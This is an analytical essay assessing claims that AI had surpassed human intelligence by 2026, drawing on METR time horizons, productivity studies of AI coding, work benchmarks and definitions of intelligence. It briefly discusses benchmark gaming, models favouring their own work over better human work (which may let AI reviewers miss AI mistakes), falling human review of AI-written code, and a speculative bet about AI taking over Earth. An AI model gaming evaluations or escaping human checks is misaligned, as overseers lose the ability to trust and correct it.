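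Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally either. A count from the same data is easier to trust. Cotra reports that of the 19 software tasks METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the curve and warned that it could not reliably measure above 16 hours with its task set. Building longer tasks is slow and expensive because people have to spend days on each one to time it. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* estimated that the existing, incomplete set of timings took several researcher-years.

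METR published a new version on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

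Cotra's forecasts are a fair test of whether the pace surprised people who follow it closely. In January she guessed that the task length would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A working week is near the top of that range, and it was reached with a month and a half left in the year. The blog's forecast of 60 hours by July still looks too high. METR changed its tasks between the forecasts and the measurement, so neither comparison is exact.

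### How far to trust the slope

The trend is less uncertain than the individual horizons. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time it takes for the horizon to double would be the same. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, correcting the error would move the whole line down without changing its slope.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. A consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be distorted if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people,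 which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. The public data isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

Nguyen and Fithian question what the line means, and their objection is harder to dismiss. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AIs' own results and found that it hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on the chart. By February 2026 the leading models were past this range, so the finding doesn't diminish their recent gains. But equal steps on the chart aren't necessarily equal steps in ability, and difficulty may also rise unevenly among tasks longer than those METR has tried.

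*How to game the METR plot* argues that in 2025 only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which the best models had then reached, and that because the tasks' topics were public, a company could tune a model to them unintentionally. A reply to the post accepts that the current figures are noisy and easy to game, but bases its case for the trend on six years of data and similar trends in other sets of tasks. METR makes a similar defense in its January note. It stands by the long-run slope, which it then estimated as a doubling every six or seven months, but does not claim precision for any particular model. The note's author had "no idea" whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

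### Whose hours, and what kind of work

A "12-hour task" takes 12 hours for somebody who has never seen the project. METR chose this measure so that people and AI would start on equal terms, and it compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers. When METR tested a small set of fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI performed as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held for longer jobs, a 12-hour horizon would mean work that an experienced insider could do in roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

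The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work, an unevenness that Smith's critics point to. METR's follow-up study found that horizons in several other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. The January note puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

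Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, their goals are clear, and a program marks the result. METR admits that this is a problem, because companies train their models extensively on such tasks, so the benchmark is likely to overstate the models' ability at least a little. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. They found that models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, but that performance on these tasks was improving at a similar rate. METR cites this second finding when critics say that the curve describes only toy problems. It is a decent answer but a limited one, because a program could mark even the messiest task in that set.

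In its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, and METR's own staff do the first for a living.

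Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the chart is badly misleading about real work. Naam compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use, and finds the METR-style horizons 33 and 41 times longer. METR did not measure these horizons. Other people extrapolated them from a different index of AI ability, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is in the direction that METR's results on messy tasks would suggest, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

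METR agrees with much of this. It says on its page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and aims that no program can score. The January note adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably need more complicated help each time. METR had to study separately how much AI speeds up research, as it did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

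### Were long tasks ceasing to be a weakness?

Smith was right in February that AI models could complete increasingly long programming tasks when the goal was clear. A year earlier, the best models had managed tasks of less than two hours. Opus 4.6 could handle much longer ones, whether its true figure was 7 hours or 14, and by November the estimate was a working week.

Kwa and colleagues also offer some evidence that the models were learning to keep going, as well as to write better code. They read through samples of failed attempts by an older model, GPT-4, and a newer one, o1. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, and o1 did so in only 2 of 32. A person who makes a mistake in the first hour of a long job has to notice and recover, or the remaining hours are wasted, and this is just what early agents were bad at. (The newer model had a different bad habit.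 It gave up too soon in 16 of its 32 failures, twice as many as GPT-4, though it was failing at harder tasks.)

Smith needs more than this, because he uses the chart to support a forecast about mental work in general. Most long human projects have goals that shift, colleagues who disagree, and results that take months to judge. METR's November tests suggest that AI was still weak at some of this when its horizon for checkable tasks had reached a week. A sceptic could fairly say that the chart shows AI overcoming its weakness at long tasks, and that its weakness at tasks that are hard to check is a separate problem.

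Smith's second claim, about who makes the decisions, depends even more on the kind of work that METR has not tested. In its January note, METR wrote that a three-year horizon could describe an AI that does a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no manager. METR could not choose between the two because none of its tasks involved going back to a human partway through.

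## AI-written software and other paid work

Programming was the first paid occupation in which AI agents moved from tests to everyday work. Smith wrote that agents were "taking over much of software engineering". People still checked the code for problems, but his most concrete prediction was that this would become "uneconomical", because AI would write software consistently better than humans could and at a tiny fraction of the price. As examples, he cited a remark by a Spotify executive and an experiment by CNBC journalists.

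### Spotify's best developers

Gustav Söderström, one of Spotify's two chief executives, made the remark on a call with investors in February 2026. According to Business Chief's *Why Spotify's Co-CEO Says Top Engineers No Longer Code*, he said that his most senior engineers "haven't written a single line of code since December" and added that they "only generate code and supervise it". Smith reported the first part but left out the second, the part that bears on his prediction about checking.

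The engineers were using an internal system called Honk, which TechSpot says runs on Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Söderström gave the example of an engineer on the way to work who asks for a bug fix from a phone, gets back a new version of the app, and approves it before reaching the office. This engineer no longer types code but still chooses what to fix and decides whether the fix is good enough.

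Söderström was repeating what some of his staff had told him, to an audience that wanted to hear it, and he didn't say how many engineers he meant. Senior engineers tend to spend a good part of their time on design and review anyway. His remark is decent evidence that a large company trusted AI to write code for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but no evidence that supervision was becoming unnecessary.

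### The copy of Monday.com

Monday.com is an Israeli company that sells subscription software for managing projects and teams. On 5 February 2026 CNBC reported on an experiment in which two of its journalists, neither a programmer, asked Claude to build a replacement for the software. In under an hour they had a working version with project boards, assigned team members and menus for the status of each task. Smith wrote that the company's share price "promptly crashed".

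Monday.com's stock did crash, by nearly 21% on 9 February, but the company had published its results that day. Globes' *Monday.com plunges again following guidance* reports that the company expected revenue of $1.452–1.462 billion in 2026, while analysts had hoped for $1.48 billion. That meant growth of 18–19%, down from 27% the year before. The company also expected a lower profit margin and dropped its 2027 revenue target of $1.8 billion, according to Calcalist's *Monday stock drops despite earnings beat as SaaS era wobbles*. *Monday.com crashes as soft 2026 guidance, withdrawn long-term targets overshadow Q4 beat* (2026) also cites unfavourable exchange rates and uneven demand from customers who sign up online without talking to a salesperson.

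The shares had fallen on earlier results days, by 29.8% in August 2025 and 12.3% that November. Both times, the company's outlook disappointed investors, which was enough to explain the fall without a home-made copy of the app.

AI played some part in the February fall. Investors had been selling software shares for weeks because they thought customers would soon have AI agents write their programs (Fortune, 2026). By 6 February, an index of North American software shares had lost more than 20% since the start of the year, while the wider market was flat (Struta, 2026). Monday.com's finance chief also mentioned AI development when he withdrew the 2027 target. The analyst newsletter 94040 said in *Monday's Retreat* that vibe-coding tools could be a decent alternative for a small business, but that it was hard to imagine many mainstream companies building their own software. AI probably contributed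 through investors' fears, and perhaps through the loss of some small customers. The CNBC copy illustrated those fears, but there is no good reason to think it caused the fall.

After the crash, Monday.com's shares kept falling until April and then rose 81% by late October, according to Globes' *Layoffs and AI agents lift monday.com 80% since April* (2026). Meanwhile the company laid off about 620 people, a fifth of its workforce, and turned its product into a system in which AI agents do some of the customers' work. *How monday.com transformed its platform into an agent-first product* (Todorova, 2026) describes how the company built this system around Claude, the same AI that had produced the copy. In November Globes reported that quarterly revenue was up 19% on the year and that the company had raised its annual forecast, although the shares were still 40% below their January level. If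 businesses had been replacing bought software with their own in large numbers, Monday.com's sales should have been among the first to fall.

### Twice as many pull requests

Measurements of what programmers produce are better evidence than either anecdote. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are batches of changes that programmers submit for review before the changes become part of the main program. Staff could use as much AI as they liked, so the company is close to a best case for productivity gains from AI.

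The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target about two months early.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI, because the developers who adopted it first were already far more productive than their colleagues. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore overstate AI's effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools. The increase was larger for developers who had used them more, reaching about 50% at the level of use in April 2026.

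The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once. Better AI models may have caused it, or something unrelated to AI, and the data don't show which. He and his colleagues therefore put AI's effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two stricter statistical methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. Those methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use, but their results are still a good reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

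Programmers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their changes into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that reverse an earlier change, a sign of obvious breakages, made up a slightly smaller share than before. This is a crude test of quality, though, because it misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that works today but will be hard to maintain in three years.

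The gains varied a lot. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although this may be because productive people find more uses for AI. AI raised output by 44% in newer code and by about 12% in code begun before 2022, but the smaller increase could have been due to chance. A randomised trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI when they worked on open-source projects, many of them old and large.

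### From code to products

A pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to finished releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because an apparent non-user from the same year might have been using AI privately.

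These are their estimates for developers who adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| What they counted | Amount after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% increase often cited in accounts of the study is for commits, and the last row shows a 30% increase. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software themselves.

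Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work people do after the code is written. People have to review the changes, test the product and decide that it is ready, and AI had sped up those steps much less than the writing. A slow step holds back a fast one more when the two are hard to substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of zero, code and human effort would be like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes would be worthless without right ones to match. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is not far from zero.

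A simplified version of their model shows what this means. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next stage, and Y what comes out of that stage. If code and effort have equal weight, then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Start with X and H both at 1, so that Y is 1 as well. If AI doubles the code and people do no more than before, Y rises to only 1.21. Put that 1.21 through a second stage of the same kind, again with no extra human effort, and the result is 1.09. Even an infinite amount of code would raise the output of the first stage only to 1.26. If people could double their effort too, the output would double.

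The two studies are consistent, because programmers can submit twice as many changes while their employers release only a little more software. The bottleneck isn't permanent, since AI can also learn to test and review code. In the model, any help with testing and review matters far more than additional code.

Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces and found many more new apps in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a smaller increase on Google Play, and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study also doesn't cover programs that businesses write for themselves, such as a scheduling tool for one office, which vibe coding makes easy to produce.

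The gain is hard to see across a whole economy. If programmers earn 3% of all wages in a country and each finishes 30% more software, national output per hour rises by about 0.9%. That is a one-time rise, spread over the years the change takes. Statisticians also tend to value software that a company makes for its own use by what it cost to make, so cheaper programming can look like less output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range for the past two years.

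That number is limited evidence for scepticism, because most of the programmers in these studies were adding new tools to their existing routines. Companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, as He and colleagues recall, but saw the benefit only after reorganising their work and retraining their staff.

### Freelance jobs and research tasks

Smith expected AI to overtake people in other mental work too. The broadest test of that so far is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and game development. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. The AI receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The score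 is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Many failed for mundane reasons such as corrupt files, missing parts or amateurish-looking work. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, about twice as many as the company's own Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is the best evidence that AI's progress isn't confined to mathematics and code, because the projects include work that no program can grade, such as animations and floor plans.

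The projects do suit AI in one respect, because a freelancer's brief is more or less complete at the start and the index leaves out jobs that need discussions with the client or teamwork. The client also has to check all the results to find the 41% that are good.

The Epoch AI test in which Hong found that all six models fell short was stricter. Epoch took the tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against what it expects from an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Neither fully met the standard on any task. The models came closest to success on an analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

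In the research tasks, the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. Despite the 82% average, an editor can't fix these faults in the last half-hour, because a report that leads with the wrong finding may need rewriting from the beginning.

One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, and an organisation that grades work against its own standards will favour people it has trained. Even so, the contrast with the freelance projects makes sense, because a client can accept or reject an animation by looking at it, whereas a research organisation needs someone to notice when the question is wrong. The models were weakest at roughly that kind of judgement.

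### Will people stop checking?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, people had already begun to check code less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews also became less detailed. Humans commented on about 39% of pull requests in early 2025, but only 21% a year later. Towards the end of the study, the company was letting AI approve some changes automatically.

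Smith's prediction appears to have come true here within months, but for a different reason. He thought people would stop checking AI's code because it would be too good to justify the expense. At this company, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, and the reviewers couldn't keep up.

Whether a human check is worth paying for depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that a change contains a fault the automated reviewer missed, c the chance that a human reviewer catches it, L the loss if nobody does, and k the cost of the review. The check pays for itself if

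p × c × L > k

Suppose a review costs $50 and a reviewer catches half of the remaining faults. If a fault in an internal web page costs $500, the review is worthwhile only when more than one change in five has such a fault. If a fault in a payment system costs $500,000, the review is worthwhile down to one change in 5,000. As AI improves, fewer changes have faults, so human review stops being worthwhile for the web page long before it does for the payment system. The loss from each fault doesn't fall as faults become rarer, and may well grow as companies use AI-written code for more important things.

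Smith's forecast also assumes that human reviewers will stay as skilled as they are now. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, gives a reason to doubt this. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar code library, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz about the material afterward, those who had used AI averaged 50%, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

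The trial was small and tested people minutes after one short session, so it doesn't show what happens to a programmer over five years. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter a lot. Participants who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code. Shen told Scientific American that the goal "shouldn't be to use AI to avoid cognitive effort". A company that wants twice as many pull requests by next June may not leave its junior staff much time to ask for explanations.

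The obvious alternative is to have AI review AI-written code, which is mostly what the company did. This works if the reviewing model catches the writing model's mistakes. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own work to better human work is worrying here, because a reviewer with the same preferences as the author may also miss the same mistakes.

Mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read, but they had an exact statement of what it was supposed to prove. Most software has no exact statement of what it is supposed to do. If a customer wants a less annoying booking page, someone has to look at the new page and decide whether it is less annoying.

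Smith is probably right that people will stop reading most ordinary code line by line. This already seems to be happening, and it makes economic sense for cheaper kinds of software. He gave much less support for the idea that all human checking will disappear, since a person who knows what is wanted still has to decide what a program should do and whether it does it. These studies also don't show that AI-written code is "consistently much better" than human code. The flat rate of reversals at one company suggests that it is about as good, though that is a crude measure. Companies may stop checking anyway, because reviewers are scarce and their competitors aren't waiting. People would then be giving up control of the code before AI had become good enough to justify it.

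## What "smartest" can mean, and whether intelligence has a ceiling

By late 2026 AI was better than almost everyone at proving theorems, very productive at writing code, and still poor at noticing which finding in a research report mattered. Deciding which side is smarter requires turning a mixed record like this into a ranking. Smith did so by claiming that humans are, or soon will be, behind "in any meaningful functional sense". "Functional" means only results count. "Any" makes the claim stronger, because it implies that every sensible way of combining the results puts AI first.

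### Can a submarine swim?

Smith's submarine comparison recalls a well-known remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In a 1984 keynote address, *The threats to computing science*, Dijkstra said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Mind Hacks' *Dijkstra on thinking machines* (2005) quotes the full sentence. Whether submarines swim depends more on English usage than on submarines, and shipbuilders have never needed to decide. People say that aeroplanes fly, even though their wings don't flap, but hardly anyone says that submarines swim.

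Dijkstra used the submarine comparison to dismiss the question of whether machines can think. Smith uses it to answer the question of who performs better, which requires a standard of performance that depends on the task. A submarine may be faster than a tuna, but a tuna finds its own food, heals its own wounds and reproduces.

Some critics reject the functional approach altogether. The philosopher Shannon Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor argues that the label "superhuman" hides what people care about in being human. Smith can agree with most of this, because he calls the human way of thinking "pretty special" and claims only that it is less effective. Her objection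 is stronger where qualities such as empathy affect the result, as when a nurse has to notice that a patient is frightened. A functional ranking then has to include empathy, and someone has to decide how much it counts.

### Two definitions of intelligence

The best-known attempt to avoid such decisions is a formula. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who later worked at Google DeepMind, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any task that a computer could simulate, from guessing coin tosses to playing chess, and it pays the agent a reward for doing well. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add up an agent's rewards over all of them:

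Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is the environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a game with a 10-bit description counts 32 times as much as one with a 15-bit description. Σ means the products of weight and expected reward are added together across environments.

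The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would have a very low total because it would earn a high reward in one environment and almost none in the others. Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if someone had changed the rules.

Nobody can use the formula to rank people and AI, though. No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score, but they suspected it might not be very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information.

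The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, under these weights, almost the whole score comes from environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

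Hutter himself later helped show how much the score depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language changes which programs are short, and therefore which environments get large weights. One can design a language that gives most of the weight to an environment where the agent receives normal rewards as long as it follows a fixed routine, and no rewards ever again once it departs from that routine. An agent that simply follows the routine then gets nearly the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such a language exists for any routine a computer could carry out, and conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". These languages are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected simple, natural ones to rank highly intelligent machines in much the same way. But they admitted that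 no one had found an elegant way to pick the right one.

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring performance in the first place. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task, and the result may be useless for a task nobody prepared it for. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

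value × skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more the test differs from the practice. Suppose a person reaches club standard at a new board game after 50 games, and a program needs five million. They now have the same skill, but if they started with similar knowledge, Chollet would call the person much more intelligent.

His own test, ARC, consists of puzzles made of coloured squares. The test-taker sees about three examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. He designed the puzzles to need only what people know from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and how to count small numbers.

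On this definition, most of Smith's evidence does not measure intelligence. Chollet writes that "comparing maximum realized skill does not constitute an intelligence comparison", and an Olympiad medal shows realised skill. He also distinguishes between a system that learns and the fixed program it produces. A language model in daily use is closer to the fixed program, since its internal numbers no longer change. A physicist who commented on one of Smith's essays at Noahpinion called today's models flies trapped "in cognitive amber". A model can still pick up a pattern from examples in a conversation, however.

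*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares the two approaches. Definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so narrow that it measures ability at one kind of puzzle. For Smith's purposes, skill is usually the fairer test. A bank that wants to catch fraud doesn't care if its program needed far more examples than a person would. Learning efficiency matters when examples are scarce, as with a new disease or an opponent who keeps changing tactics.

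Both definitions still use weights. Chollet's formula gives each task a value, which he calls subjective, and he thinks a human point of view is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

### How the ranking reverses

A small example shows what the weights can do. Imagine a person and an AI who both take two tests, one in mathematics and one in running a project with other people. The scores are invented:

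| | Mathematics | Project | Total if mathematics counts for 70% | Total if it counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 90 | 48 | 72 |
| AI | 90 | 50 | 78 | 62 |

An employer who needs theorems proved and one who needs a project manager will disagree about which candidate is smarter, and neither is wrong. The candidates' total scores are equal when mathematics has a weight of 40%.

If the AI improves at projects from 50 to 80, it is still worse at them than the person, but the person has the higher total only if mathematics counts for less than one seventh of it. Once the AI passes 90, it has the higher total with any weights.

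AI is "arguably" smarter than humans if at least one reasonable way of weighting different abilities favours it, but it is smarter "in any meaningful functional sense" only if every reasonable weighting does. AI could meet the stricter standard without being better at everything, because few people would give most of the weight to the last thing humans do better. But it would have to be at least close behind humans on the tasks that people consider important, and in late 2026 it was hard to tell how close it was on tasks with no clear right answer.

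### Questions that are easy for people

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that seem too easy to ask, at the other end of the scale from theorems. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models without search or other tools.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To test whether a model that gets something right will keep getting it right, the researchers arranged the questions in groups of four, each with one original and three close variants. A model passed a group only if it answered every question correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models passed an average of 86% of the groups.

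If a model answered correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes were random, it would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The models did much better than that because they tended to fail the same question repeatedly and answer close variants of it correctly. A user could avoid the questions a model fails after finding them, but they are hard to find in advance because close variants look alike.

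Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. More calculation before answering hardly reduced these errors. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high effort to low cut its consistency score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

The human results don't show that people are still ahead on easy questions. Four people tried each original question once, without a calculator, and gave the right answer 90.8% of the time. The researchers never tested them for consistency, but nobody can get 16 answers right more often than they get the first one right. If the variants are equally hard, people could not have averaged above 90.8% on such a test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, give or take about four points, so at best people would have roughly tied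 with it.

Even this comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, which raises the human score. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, which makes the exam harder for AI than ordinary use.

The exam is better evidence that people and AI find different things easy. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76%). In the final set, the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). People also made mistakes one might expect from a machine. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

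The rankings of AI models also reverse from one test to another. Claude Fable 5.2 had completed about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard as GPT-6 Astra, but it came ninth in this exam, with a consistency score of 73.7%, while GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 83.4%. Safety refusals account for a few points of the gap. If even language models have no agreed order, a single scale is unlikely to describe well how people compare with AI.

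### "Superintelligence is already here, today"

Smith refined his first claim in March 2026, in an essay with this title that Asia Times republished. By then he argued that AI didn't have to catch up with the best human judgement, and he no longer predicted that it would.

A hundred years ago, Smith writes, people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as parts of intelligence. Then computers became far better than humans at both, and people began to reserve the word for what computers couldn't do, such as talking and recognising patterns. Language models are now roughly as good as people at those things too, and they still have a computer's speed and memory. An AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and is an expert in every subject at once. Smith calls this combination superintelligence, even if the AI reasons no better than a fairly smart person.

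One of Smith's examples is a laboratory where AI chose experiments on protein production and robots carried them out, cutting the production cost by 40%. He credits the work to Google, although it used OpenAI's GPT-5. In an account he quotes, the system tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a researcher might manage 20 or 30 in a good month. At that pace, one round would take the researcher 17 to 25 years. A good researcher would skip most of the 6,000, and knowing which to skip is part of what people mean by intelligence, but a system may not need that knowledge if tests are cheap enough for it to try every combination.

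Smith responds to the objection that AI's abilities are uneven by comparing people with animals. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and his rabbit can distinguish sounds more finely than he can. No one concludes from this that people aren't really intelligent, and these weaknesses didn't stop people from taking over the planet.

AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends the same position with a parody, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". The parody's mock argument is that no machine can be larger than a human, because nobody can say whether "larger" refers to height, weight or volume. Yet a bus is clearly larger than a human. A vague concept can still have clear cases, and an AI far enough ahead of humans would be a clear case of "smarter".

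The parody is a good reply to anyone who says that "smarter than humans" can never mean anything. It doesn't show that AI in 2026 was already smarter than humans in the way that a bus is bigger than a person. A bus exceeds a person in height, weight and volume, so it is bigger however those measures are combined. The language models of 2026 were ahead of humans on some measures and behind on others, so the comparison depends on how much each measure counts. One of the newsletter's readers expected even very capable AIs to keep some weaknesses that look incredibly dumb, though they might learn to work around them, just as people learn to switch on the light before entering a dark room.

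The chimpanzee argument is more useful to Smith because it shows which abilities should count most for his second claim. If the question is who will control the future, a better working memory matters only if it helps to gain control. Smith bets that AI could take over Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and fully automated production of AI. AI didn't have these things, so his bet suggests that superintelligence in his March sense isn't enough by itself to take humanity's destiny out of human hands.

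Some of Smith's readers thought he was using "superintelligence" too loosely. One commented that the term normally means a general intelligence more powerful than a human one, so a system far below human level at many common-sense tasks doesn't qualify. Another asked a scientist who had spent months on a project with AI why he was still working if his assistant was superintelligent. Comparing humans with AI also leaves out the computers that people already use. A biologist with a search engine, a database and a statistics program also has access to a computer's memory and speed. AI can also do the reasoning without waiting for the biologist, which matters most when a job has thousands of small steps.

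The computer scientist Cal Newport, who also wrote *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He writes that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and that making language models bigger "won't be nearly enough".

Newport and Smith could both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other completely, because they mean different things. Newport means AI "much too capable for us to control", which is close to Yudkowsky's sense. The sense Smith used in March covers programs that people use every day and can switch off.

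As a forecast, Newport's denial needs more support than he gives it. He says that many key innovations are missing but doesn't name them, and he dismisses the idea that AI will help find them as a trope from the 1960s. Since his essay came out on 10 September, systems built on language models have settled the Riemann hypothesis and many other open problems. These results fit poorly with the idea that the method is nearing its limits. They don't refute him, because proving a theorem is far from escaping human control. But it is no longer safe to rule out a use of language models just because nobody can describe in advance how it would work.

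### Can intelligence run out of room?

In a July essay on Noahpinion, Smith asked why the world had changed so little if it now contained superintelligence. One possible answer was that intelligence has a ceiling and people were already near it. He had raised this idea in March. Talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, he wrote, but Tao would just sound like a fairly smart man on the subject of lunch, where superhuman advice may not be possible.

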